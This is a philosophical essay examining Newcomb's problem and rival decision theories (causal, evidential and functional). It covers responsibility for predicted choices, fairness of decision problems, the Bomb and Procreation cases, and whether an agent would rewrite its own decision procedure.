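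An ordinary prediction doesn't cause the act, which supports the agent's responsibility for what she does. But the act doesn't cause the prediction either, which makes it harder to see how she could be responsible for what is in the box.

### What did the predictor read?

Whether the agent is responsible depends largely on what the predictor read. It may have read the output itself, as a programmer does by proving what a short program will return. It may have read a disposition, as someone does who expects a philosopher to take both boxes because she has always defended two-boxing, though she might still act against that disposition. Or it may have read a decision that the agent had already made or begun to make.

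In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) defends this possibility. He had been a firm two-boxer since 1976 and still considers himself a causal decision theorist, but he now argues for taking one box. He starts from Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, she gets the money whether or not she later drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink. She can foresee this, so it seems she can't form the intention.

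Spohn replies that she can decide before midnight if she really decides, which includes refusing to reconsider. Her decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The money is worth more to her than a few hours of sickness, so a causal theorist can recommend making that decision. In Spohn's analysis of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision likewise causes both the prediction and the act. Ellery Eells had instead supposed that an unknown earlier factor influenced both the prediction and the decision. In that case his tickle defence applies, and the agent should take both boxes.

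One difficulty is that the agent may start thinking about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that by deliberating she may discover that she was committed to one box all along. People can believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the matter, and he thinks they can be committed to a choice in the same way. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. His suggestion is plausible for someone whose settled principles already imply one-boxing, but much less plausible for someone who finds the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing both compelling and changes her mind while deciding.

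Viger, Hoefer and Viger try to remove this difficulty by treating the decision as an extended process, like a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through comes after the ball has gone, so it can't affect the ball's flight. Yet a golfer with a sore shoulder who plans to stop her swing at impact will keep hitting bad shots, because she can't perform the first half of a good swing without the second. In their view, the Newcomb player's psychology links the predictor's interview and the final choice in a similar way. They propose amending Spohn's account so that the common cause is the first stage of this process. The player can still change her mind after the interview, because the predictor can foresee that too.

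On this view, it matters that the predictor examined this particular player. Viger, Hoefer and Viger agree that if she falls ill and a friend whom nobody has interviewed takes her place, the friend should take both boxes.

Neal objects that both accounts conflict with common sense, because people can reconsider a view and reach a very different conclusion. Spohn could answer that someone who reconsiders had never decided in his strong sense. Viger, Hoefer and Viger could answer that reconsidering is part of the process. But these answers make it hard to find a case that would count against either account, since whatever the agent finally does can show what she had already decided or begun.

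The golf comparison also has a weakness. A golfer means to complete the swing when she starts it, while a player who first hears about the boxes after the predictor has examined her has no intention about them during the examination. Viger, Hoefer and Viger extend their account even to predictions made in the remote past, and concede that only the very end of the causal chain would then consist of the player's own mental states. Such a chain can cause her decision without being part of it. Frankfurt draws this distinction when he describes the twitch that Black might use, which comes before the decision.

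In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor more plausibly read the agent's disposition or worked out her output than observed a decision she had already made. This doesn't affect whether the act is her own, since she reconsiders with her own reasons-responsive mechanism, but it does affect whether she controls the prediction. Her decision could have caused the prediction in the ordinary way only if she had made it beforehand.

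### Can she control what she doesn't cause?

Causal theorists say that the agent controls whether she takes the extra $1,000 but not whether the million is there. Viger, Hoefer and Viger quote David Lewis's complaint that two-boxers "were never given any choice about whether to have a million" and James Joyce's judgement that a one-boxer has made an irrational choice that cost her $1,000. For Joyce, she is responsible for that loss even if she receives the million.

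Fischer (2001), in *Newcomb's Problem: A Reply to Carlson*, argues that the agent should take both boxes because people can perform only acts that extend the actual past. Every future that anyone can now bring about has John F. Kennedy's assassination in its past. Similarly, the predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, and every act now open to the agent extends that past, so the dominance argument applies.

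This argument is useful because Fischer grants one of one-boxers' favourite claims, that if the agent were to take both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty. He denies that this gives her the power to make it empty. He imagines a man who can't bring himself to pick up a snake because of a childhood trauma. If the man picked one up, that would show that the trauma had never happened, but it doesn't follow that he can give himself a past without the trauma.

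Fischer was answering *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (Carlson 1998), which held that if an agent can do something, and a certain history would be actual if she did it, then she can bring about that history. The snake example shows that a statement about what would be the case doesn't by itself establish what anyone can do. But the man in the example can't pick up the snake, while both sides agree that Newcomb's agent can take either option. To reject Carlson's claim in her case, Fischer has to rely on his premise that her options all share the actual past. A one-boxer who thinks she has some control over the prediction will reject that premise.

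Fischer himself makes an exception. He recommends taking both boxes if the predictor is always right but could have been wrong, and taking only one if it could not have been wrong.

Some one-boxers use exact copies to argue that an agent can control something without causing it. In one example, engineers run two copies of a deterministic mind in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard, too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. If one copy wants "hello" to appear on the distant board, she only has to write it on her own. If someone offers her ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, she will fail, however unpredictably she tries to act. These one-boxers conclude that she controls the distant board in the sense that matters for choosing, although she causes nothing there.

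They don't claim that she changes anything, since the other board never had a different word on it. But if the past and the laws of nature already determine the future, nobody can change the future in that way either, and people still control what they will do tomorrow. On this view, deciding today what a predictor expected yesterday is no more mysterious than deciding what was always going to happen tomorrow.

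The idea is more intuitive if a player can practice Newcomb's game with toy money as often as she likes. She might reach for one box and grab the other at the last moment, or choose according to the number of letters in a sentence she has just made up. Each time, the opaque box is full if she takes only that box and empty if she takes both. After enough rounds, she might well feel that she decides what the predictor put in it.

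This argument works best for a predictor or a copy that matches the agent even when she chooses on a whim. A predictor that relied on church membership or bowling scores would start making mistakes as soon as she based her choice on the letters in a sentence. The predictor might still be accurate when she played seriously for real money, and one-boxers can say that only this accuracy matters, but the feeling of control would have much less support.

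A causal theorist can also object that this kind of control is symmetrical. A driver controls her car without the car controlling her, whereas the two copies have equal control over each other. One-boxers accept this and say that neither copy is the other's puppet. They can add that it hardly matters whether "control" is the right word, because an agent who knows that the boards will match should take this into account when she writes. That may be enough for a theory of choice, but it isn't enough for blame, because people don't normally blame someone for another person's act merely because it was certain to match her own.

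### Is the twin's defection also hers?

If control without causation brings responsibility, each twin in the twin prisoner's dilemma could be responsible for harm that the other twin causes. Suppose that each twin has a different stranger in the next room, and that defecting also gives that stranger a painful shock. Both twins defect, and both strangers get a shock. Writers on the dilemma have concentrated on which choice has the better payoff and said little about blame, so to decide whether each twin is to blame for one shock or both, we have to extend principles that philosophers developed for other cases.

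Under Fischer and Ravizza's test, each twin is responsible for one shock, because each act comes from the mechanism of the twin who performs it. If control without causation were enough for blame, each twin would be fully responsible for both shocks, and each of a hundred copies would be responsible for a hundred. But each copy pressed one button and hurt one person, and the others acted for their own reasons, so it seems wrong to hold any one copy responsible for all hundred acts.

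What she knew about the copies still affects how much blame she deserves. If she expected a hundred people to get shocks when she pressed the button, her willingness to press it is worse than that of someone who thought she had no copies. An FDT agent would therefore be right to count all hundred shocks when she deliberates. If she presses the button anyway, people can blame her more severely without treating the other copies' acts as hers.

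### The one-boxer who finds nothing

A predictor that is 99% accurate misreads one in every hundred one-boxers, and that person opens an empty box. Viger, Hoefer and Viger mention such rare errors only as exceptions to their claim about what would have happened. They don't discuss who is accountable for the empty box.

Suppose that the unlucky player reasoned exactly as the other ninety-nine did. She is as responsible as they are for taking one box. She also chose to leave the $1,000 behind, knowing that there was a 1% chance of going home with nothing. But the empty box isn't her doing, and it helps to compare two ways in which the mistake could have happened:

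| The predictor's mistake | If she takes one box | If she had taken both |
|---|---|---|
| It mixed up her file with a two-boxer's | $0 | $1,000 |
| It read her correctly, then recorded the opposite answer | $0 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor mixed up the files, the contents of the box didn't depend on her output. If it reversed the answer, they did, but in the opposite way from the one she had reason to expect. In both cases she would have made more money by taking both boxes, and the mistake was the predictor's.

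Vihvelin gives an example in which luck does affect what someone is responsible for. Two people drive drunk, and only one has a fatal accident. That driver is responsible for the death as well as for his choice, even if he couldn't have prevented the death at the moment of the accident, because he could have chosen not to drive drunk and the death was a foreseeable consequence of doing so. The unlucky one-boxer could foresee a small chance that the box would be empty, but its being empty wasn't a consequence of her taking only that box.

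The same reasoning gives a defender of FDT some grounds for crediting the other ninety-nine players with their full boxes, since those boxes did depend on their outputs in the way they expected. A causal theorist can't accept that, but she can credit many of them with having become, before the predictor examined them, people it would recognize as one-boxers. In the same way, when British universities offer places based on grades that teachers have predicted, a student who gets an offer deserves credit for the work her teachers have already seen, not for an exam she hasn't yet taken. Any such credit, however, belongs to whoever formed the disposition that the predictor read, and that may have been someone other than the player.

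### A disposition that someone else installed

In one hypothetical case, a benefactor secretly alters the agent's brain the night before the game. The predictor examines her in the morning, correctly expects her to take one box, and puts the million in it. The usual discussion of Newcomb's problem doesn't settle whether she deserves any credit for the million, but Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions help to distinguish the possibilities.

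If the benefactor gave her an irresistible urge to take only the opaque box, the act doesn't come from a reasons-responsive mechanism, so she isn't responsible for it. The million is in effect a gift from the benefactor.

Suppose he instead gave her the conviction that FDT is correct. She now thinks the problem through, takes one box for reasons she finds persuasive, and would take both if the amounts were different. Her reasoning is responsive, but it is doubtful whether it is her own yet, because she hasn't had time to come to see this way of deciding as hers. If she lived with the conviction for years, compared it with the alternatives and kept it, it could become hers, much as what people learn from their parents can become theirs.

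The predictor might be equally accurate in all of these cases, so its accuracy can't show whose disposition it read. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish having no say in one's decision procedure from having no say in one's action. The agent with the new conviction had no say in getting it, but she may still have a say in what she does with it, since she weighs the options and could respond to different payoffs. Even if the prediction depended on her output, the benefactor has a better claim to credit for the full box. He chose her decision procedure because he knew what it would return and what the predictor would then do. A functional decision theorist who wants to hold agents accountable for what is in the box therefore needs to explain what makes a decision procedure an agent's own, not just show subjunctive dependence.

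If the predictor did the installing itself, it would resemble Black in the version of Frankfurt's story where he interferes. It would no longer be predicting what the agent was going to do anyway, and the credit or blame for her choice would shift to the predictor. Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem exclude this, because they allow the examination to bore the participants but not to change how they think in any more serious way.

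## Does coming away richer show that one-boxing is rational?

Coming away richer shows that it pays to be someone the predictor expects to take one box. It doesn't by itself show that taking one box is rational, because one-boxers also find the opaque box full far more often. Against a predictor with 99% accuracy, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. Decision theorists call the argument from this gap "Why ain'cha rich?", after the title of David Lewis's 1981 paper.

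Yudkowsky and Soares think their other arguments for FDT get their force from this one. They expect followers of every theory to agree that it would be great news if a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted out of life. They suggest it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children in case the children adopted it and did worse.

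### Was the million ever within reach?

Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978 that a predictor who rewards irrational choices will make irrational people rich, and that this is no reason to think them rational. Lewis in 1981 and Joyce in 1999 defended two-boxing in a similar way. The opaque box is already empty when a typical two-boxer arrives, so she can leave with $1,000 or nothing, and she takes the $1,000. A typical one-boxer can leave with $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and she takes the smaller sum. On this view, the one-boxer ends up richer because she had better options, even though she didn't choose the best of them.

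In later work, the philosophers Adam Bales and Ian Wells examine whether the comparison gives both agents the same opportunities. Suppose, for example, that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and that the predictor is right about 99 of each.

| | 100 one-boxers | 100 two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 99 players get $1,000,000 each | 1 player gets $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 1 player gets nothing | 99 players get $1,000 each |
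| Average winnings | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Whether the box was full or empty, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers whose box had the same contents, as the dominance argument implies. One-boxers are richer on average only because nearly all of them had full boxes. Causal theorists conclude that we should compare people who had the same opportunity, and that two-boxers do better in every such comparison.

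One-boxers can object that comparing only players whose boxes held the same amount hides the benefit of taking one box. Similarly, a trial of a blood pressure drug would find no benefit if it compared only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure, because the drug helps by lowering blood pressure. The objection assumes that what is in the box depends on the choice, which causal theorists deny. The winnings therefore can't settle the dispute, because we have to know what depends on the choice before we can tell which comparison is fair.

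### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Anyone can invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Its followers usually do badly, but they do very well against a predictor who rewards them and punishes everyone else. Nobody would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically, and a causal theorist can claim that one-boxers' winnings in Newcomb's problem are no better a reason to take one box.

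Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a theory known to give bad advice elsewhere may owe an isolated success to a predictor who rewards irrationality. They think EDT is such a theory, because of its advice in the smoking lesion problem. But explaining FDT's success this way begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. Moreover, the predictor in the alphabet case rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes they will take, so someone who predictably took one box out of a dislike for transparent boxes would also get the million.

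Causal theorists also support the charge of irrationality by comparing one-boxing to giving up smoking in the lesion case. In reply, Yudkowsky imagined offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first, made before the predictor examined her, would make her take one box. The second, made before the cancer spread, would stop her from smoking. She would accept the first, because it makes the million much more likely, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. So the two cases differ even by the standards of CDT. However, the argument shows only that they differ before the prediction, and the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses after it.

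### What makes a problem fair?

No theory does best in every problem, because a predictor could always single out the theory's followers and punish them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Scanning an agent's brain and punishing her for following CDT would be unfair. Giving $1,000,000 to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would also be unfair, because the payment would depend on what they would do in a different problem.

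In a footnote, they describe a game that this definition doesn't handle well. The game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. Suppose the players choose between two buttons. The FDT agent presses the same button as her copy and always loses, while a follower of CDT or EDT might press the other button and win. The game still seems to meet the definition, because only the choice of button affects the outcome.

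Yudkowsky and Soares find the game intuitively unfair to her. They think her result should be compared with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes acting like a copy of a CDT agent. But they don't know how to convert every problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, or whether a match always exists. Calling every game with a copy of the player unfair wouldn't help, because it would exclude the twin prisoner's dilemma, one of their main cases against CDT.

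Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the definition of a fair problem is not neutral. The two sides disagree about what the outcome depends on. If statistical dependence is what matters, EDT will often do better than FDT. If the outcome may depend only on what the agent can now affect, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings also depend on what is already in the opaque box, which she can no longer affect. Schwarz can vaguely see a sense of "depends" in which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

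Schwarz added a case called Newcomb's Revenge in his 2022 paper *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes look the same, but the predictor has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original problem. It puts the million in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and leaves the box empty if she would take only one. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. People committed to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000, and those committed to two-boxing get $1,001,000.

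If the predictor never makes mistakes, someone who faces each problem once collects $1,001,000 in total as a one-boxer and $1,002,000 as a two-boxer. Being a one-boxer pays better overall only if the original problem makes up more than about 50.03% of the encounters. Schwarz argues that nobody can say which disposition is more profitable without knowing more about the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call Newcomb's Revenge unfair, because the payoff depends on behaviour in another problem. Schwarz sees no reason to treat it differently from the original, since both predictors reward a disposition. Whether the two cases are alike depends on the old disagreement about whether a present choice can affect the forecast. An FDT agent thinks her present output determines the forecast in the original problem but not in the Revenge, while a causal theorist thinks her present choice affects it in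 neither.

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that vengeful demons are rare, but people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character. The reader said this can have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. Someone who repays trust for these reasons isn't giving up anything she values more, so she may not be in a Newcomb problem.

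### A bomb in plain sight

Even in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares consider fair, following FDT can occasionally be very expensive. They describe a blackmailer whose program will publish a damaging secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. The secret would harm the blackmailer too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents would pay, so she blackmails them. FDT agents would refuse, so they lose $1,000,000 if she wrongly predicts that they will pay.

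Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is less than the $1,000 it costs to be someone who pays. The FDT agent therefore refuses even if the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay, and she loses $1,000,000 that she could have saved for $1,000. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay.

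In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case that makes the consequences of such a policy much harder to accept. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. She can see a bomb in Left that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right. It left a note saying that it had predicted she would take Right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so she can't be protecting a reputation.

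CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right. FDT recommends Left. Suppose that the forecast concerns what she would do on seeing the bomb, and that dying is again as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The expected losses of the two policies are

> take Left on seeing the bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁸
>
> take Right on seeing the bomb: almost exactly $100

An agent who would take Left almost never finds a bomb there, so she nearly always saves the $100. FDT would recommend Right only if the predictor was wrong more than once in 10,000 cases, or if she valued her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. But the agent in the story already has the bomb in front of her, so she isn't choosing between a tiny risk and a small fee.

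MacAskill thinks the advice breaks a rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks every decision theory should respect. Under this rule, an agent who is certain of the facts and of what each option would bring should take the best option. She doesn't need to calculate expected values to choose between losing $100 and burning to death. He adds that the rule could be restated for agents who are almost certain.

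Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that the description of Bomb already includes the chance of ending up in that situation, since it gives the predictor's error rate. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all the outcomes this allows. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who takes Left does better than someone who takes Right. He compares rejecting FDT because of the one bad outcome to rejecting a good bet because it lost.

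The comparison with gambling leaves out that the agent in Bomb can still save her life by taking Right, whereas a gambler who learns that she has lost can no longer withdraw her stake. If the agent takes Left, she is more like a gambler who sees the dice land badly and could take back her money, but leaves it on the table because the bet was a good one. Defending that choice requires claiming that she should still act on the odds from before the dice landed, which MacAskill denies.

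Another commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she took it, and a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, so updateless decision theory also recommends Right. The disagreement arises only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

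In that case, some defenders suggest that the agent should doubt whether she is real. A reader of Schwarz's 2018 post quoted a version of this argument from dxu, a LessWrong user. According to dxu, someone who refuses to pay a reliable blackmailer is very likely only a hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer imagined before deciding what to do. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. The argument has some force if the predictor runs conscious simulations, but Schwarz is right that refusing to pay can't make a real person hypothetical.

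*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it, but loses out if the company refuses, so it attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company that would never pay is almost always safe, but loses a lot on the very rare occasion when the extortionist misjudges it. People are used to the idea that a threat or a promise can be worth making even though carrying it out would hurt whoever made it.

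The essay concludes that "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and that the word "rational" probably doesn't settle which is right. The comparison explains why a company would want a policy of refusing. It is less useful for defending the agent in Bomb, because she has nobody left to deter. Critics would also ask whether the company should still refuse once the data are gone and no one will ever hear of its decision.

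### A miserable parent

In Bomb, people who follow FDT at least do better on average. Schwarz designed another case, Procreation, to show that they can do worse even when there is no predictor. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that having one would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather live miserably than not exist.

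To see how FDT handles this, suppose that her life is worth 60 to her if she has a child and 100 if she doesn't, and that not existing is worth 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended against having children, there would be a 50% chance that her father had not had her. FDT compares

> have a child: 60
>
> have no child: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

The FDT agent has the child and is miserable. A CDT agent in her position takes her own existence for granted, compares 60 with 100, and has no child. The FDT agent does worse because she treats her father's decision as depending on the output of the theory they share, not because anyone is punishing her for using FDT.

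Several readers of Schwarz's post objected that the case is impossible. If the father had a child for the same reason, then his own father must have faced the same choice, and so on back to someone who had no such reason. Another reader argued that the father wasn't in the same situation as the agent, because his existence didn't depend on his choice in the way hers does. Schwarz answered that he had claimed only that the agent has reason to believe her father faced the same choice, which keeps the story consistent. But if that belief is false, the case doesn't meet Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem, which requires accurate beliefs.

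One reader objected instead that the two agents face different choices. The CDT agent can have a good life or a miserable one, while the FDT agent can have a miserable life or perhaps none at all, so it means little that the CDT agent does better. Two-boxers make a very similar objection to Newcomb's problem when they complain that the one-boxer had better options. A defender of FDT who accepts the objection here needs to explain why two-boxers can't use it too.

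### What is being judged?

Much of the disagreement comes from judging different things. MacAskill uses chess to distinguish a standard of success from a procedure for achieving it. The standard is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early. In the same way, an act can be right although the best procedure for making decisions would not have led to it. A causal theorist can give separate answers to four questions:

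| What she judges | Her question | Her answer in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| An act | What will this act cause now? | Take both boxes |
| A disposition | What would it have been best to be disposed to do before the prediction? | Take one box |
| A decision procedure | Which rules should a person follow over her lifetime? | It depends on which problems she will face and how well she can calculate |
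| A design | What kind of agent should an engineer build? | It depends on the environment and on what the agent will care about |

MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares move between different questions. Sometimes they compare how much FDT agents earn over a lifetime, sometimes how much people would earn if they faced one problem repeatedly, and sometimes what happens in situations the agent is not in. But CDT and EDT are theories about which acts are right. He recommends using CDT to evaluate everything separately, including acts and character. He sees no contradiction in saying that defecting against a twin can be the right act while being someone who cooperates is the right character to have.

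MacAskill also denies that FDT wins as a lifelong procedure. The best theory for a daughter to follow depends on what she will face and what her parents know. If she is going to face opaque boxes that a long-dead predictor filled, and MacAskill doesn't know what is in them, he would hope she follows EDT or FDT. If he has looked inside and she hasn't, he would hope she follows CDT, because he knows she would then take an extra $1,000. Also, no human brain could do the calculations any of these theories requires at every moment.

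Demski accepts that the levels are different but thinks they should agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy selects the best acts. He suggests judging an algorithm's output for a particular input, which is narrower than judging how someone lives her whole life. He argues that, by this standard, even MacAskill's own approach implies that the best output in Bomb is "Left", provided that changing the algorithm's output would also change the simulation. A causal theorist could agree about the algorithm and still insist that the person looking at the bomb should take Right.

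According to Schwarz, which agents do better depends on how we measure success. CDT agents usually do better if we compare agents who are already in the same situation, such as standing in front of a full transparent box or holding a blackmail letter. Selfish FDT agents often do better if we also count how each theory affects which situations its followers get into, which is what an engineer would care about. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories' results across many decision problems, however those problems came about, but admits that he can't prove this is the right test.

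Schwarz also doubts that the engineer should choose FDT. She could instead build a CDT agent with different desires. An agent that cared about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own would stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma, and one that was proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would be a poor target for blackmail. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this hardly matters, because the problem practically never arises.

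A commenter, James, objected that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for reaching them. He compared thought experiments to the small automatic tests that programmers run on their code, and said a correct decision theory should get the highest score on every test, however contrived, whatever the agent wants. Schwarz replied that someone first has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails all the tests.

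### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander complains that philosophers keep claiming one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. In June 2026 he proposed a definition from the point of view of a policymaker who could influence how a whole population makes decisions, for instance through education. A theory's score is the average utility people would have if everyone followed it, written E(U(d)), where d is the theory imposed on the population and U(d) is a person's resulting utility.

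In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum in the transparent box and z the large sum that may be in the opaque one. Under a given theory,

> average winnings = x × (share who take both boxes) + z × (share whose opaque box is full).

Sjölander assumes that people's beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Everyone would collect x if they all followed CDT, and nobody would if they all followed EDT, but more people might then have full boxes. Let Δ be the increase in the share of full boxes when the policymaker imposes EDT instead of CDT. EDT scores higher if Δ is greater than x/z, and CDT scores higher if Δ is smaller.

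With the usual amounts, x/z is 0.1%. A predictor that used only age and sex would make the same forecasts whichever theory people adopted, so Δ would be zero and people would earn $1,000 more each under CDT. If the predictor also used eye movements or brain activity, a change of theory might change its forecasts. If that raised the share of full boxes by one percentage point, people would earn an average of $9,000 more under EDT. If the theory completely determined the forecast, they would earn $999,000 more under EDT.

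The measure shows that a simple comparison of winnings can mislead. If a predictor relied on age and sex, one-boxers might be much richer than two-boxers in the existing population, but teaching everyone to take one box would make everyone poorer. If the predictor detected the change, the same teaching could make them much richer. To tell which would happen, a policymaker would need to know how the predictor works as well as how much each group won.

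Sjölander compares EDT with CDT and with his own "personal decision theory", in which an agent maximizes her own expected utility rather than the average for people in her population. Like CDT, it recommends taking both boxes. He assumes that theories lead to the same forecasts if they recommend the same act to everyone, so FDT would score the same as EDT when FDT recommends one box and the same as CDT when it recommends both. A theory that randomized might do better than all of these.

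FDT has the same threshold of 0.1%, but an FDT agent considers a different output of her function, while Sjölander's policymaker changes the rule people follow before the predictor examines them. The policymaker's change affects the prediction by ordinary cause and effect, so a causal theorist can accept Sjölander's results and recommend teaching people to take one box, while still thinking that each of them should take both boxes once the predictor has finished.

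### Is FDT a theory of rational choice?

In July 2026 a debate on LessWrong turned to whether FDT and CDT answer the same question. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, by Elias Schmied, quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attributes much of the distance between LessWrong and academic philosophy to different ideas of what decision theory is for. Schmied proposes a separate name for the LessWrong project, "commitment theory". Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing a reliable blackmailer. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Decision theory would then cover the choices that this commitment leaves open.

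The proposal makes FDT's recommendations less strange, since people are used to keeping commitments that no longer benefit them. It also limits the argument from wealth. One-boxers' greater wealth is a good reason to make the commitment, but someone who never made it, or who can break it, still needs a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

Schmied doesn't think the new framing is ultimately correct. He believes LessWrong's position is closer to the truth, and offers commitment theory as a way to reach agreement on smaller claims before arguing about larger ones. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full position depends on metaphysical claims, and that these are true. One such claim is that what the agent in Bomb sees is almost certainly not real in some sense. Another participant preferred to say that the agent's decision doesn't change anything she sees, but can make her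 situation count for almost nothing compared with the other possibilities.

Wei Dai objected to the reframing because it concedes the word "rational" to the other side. Schmied answered that rationality might have two parts, one for choices and one for commitments. Dai thought this would help the theory gain acceptance but cause more confusion later. He didn't want to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational until someone had ruled out the simpler view that they should always do what is rational.

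## Would an agent keep its decision theory if it could rewrite itself?

A CDT agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take one box, as long as the predictor hadn't examined it yet. An agent that already follows the policy that is best according to its prior would not rewrite itself, at least under certain conditions. Defenders of FDT count this difference in their theory's favour. Many causal theorists see nothing wrong with a theory that sometimes makes it rational to stop following it.

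A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent following it would see no reason to replace it, even if she could. Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes she had a different one. A two-boxer's algorithm is therefore inconsistent if she hears about the game a week ahead and wishes she were a one-boxer, even if she can't edit her own code. An agent judges the alternatives by her current theory, so stability shows only that no alternative looks better by that theory's own standards. Yudkowsky knew of no general method for calculating the relative value of decision algorithms, so he tested stability one problem at a time.

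### A rewrite at noon

Suppose a program follows CDT and its only goal is to make money. At noon it gets one chance to change how it makes decisions. At one o'clock a 99% accurate predictor will read its code, and at three o'clock the program will face the usual two boxes.

The program can foresee that if it stays as it is, it will take both boxes at three, because by then its act will have no influence on what they hold. At noon it compares

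> stay as it is: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000
>
> become a one-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Every step of this calculation is causal. Rewriting the code at noon changes what the predictor reads at one o'clock, which changes what the predictor puts in the box. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, and the program would pay up to $979,000 for it.

Now suppose the predictor read the code at eleven instead. Nothing the program does at noon can change the prediction, so rewriting itself to one-box would cost it $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. It therefore keeps two-boxing, and it would pay up to $1,000 to stop someone else from turning it into a one-boxer.

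Causal theorists accept both results. Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* notes that even they think people should commit beforehand to taking only one box if they can.

### What the program would turn itself into

"Always take one box" would be a poor choice of new code, since it would throw away $1,000 whenever the predictor had looked before noon. Soares and Fallenstein work out what CDT would recommend instead. From noon onwards, the program should do whatever would have been best according to the causal calculation it could have made at noon. The resulting successor treats two identical pairs of boxes differently, depending on when the predictor read the code:

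| Time of the reading | CDT program that never rewrote itself | Successor built at noon | FDT program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| One o'clock | Both boxes | One box | One box |

If the successor can't tell when the predictor looked, it takes one box as long as the chance that this was after noon is above about 0.1%. Wrongly taking both boxes would cost it $979,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for wrongly taking one.

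Under CDT, the cut-off falls at noon only because the program changes its code then, and the change cannot influence anything earlier. Another program with the same goals and beliefs that changed its code at ten would put its cut-off at ten. At three o'clock, the two programs would make different choices about a predictor that had read them both at eleven. A causal theorist might compare them to two people, only one of whom signed a contract in time.

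Soares and Fallenstein think something is wrong with a standard that changes in this way. They imagine a CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, and each copy can rewrite itself afterwards.

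Before the copying, the agent sees that any change it makes will end up in both players. It will get 2 if it becomes a cooperator and 1 otherwise, so it rewrites itself. If it misses this chance, each player assumes after the copying that its own rewrite would not affect the other. If p is the chance that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so neither player changes.

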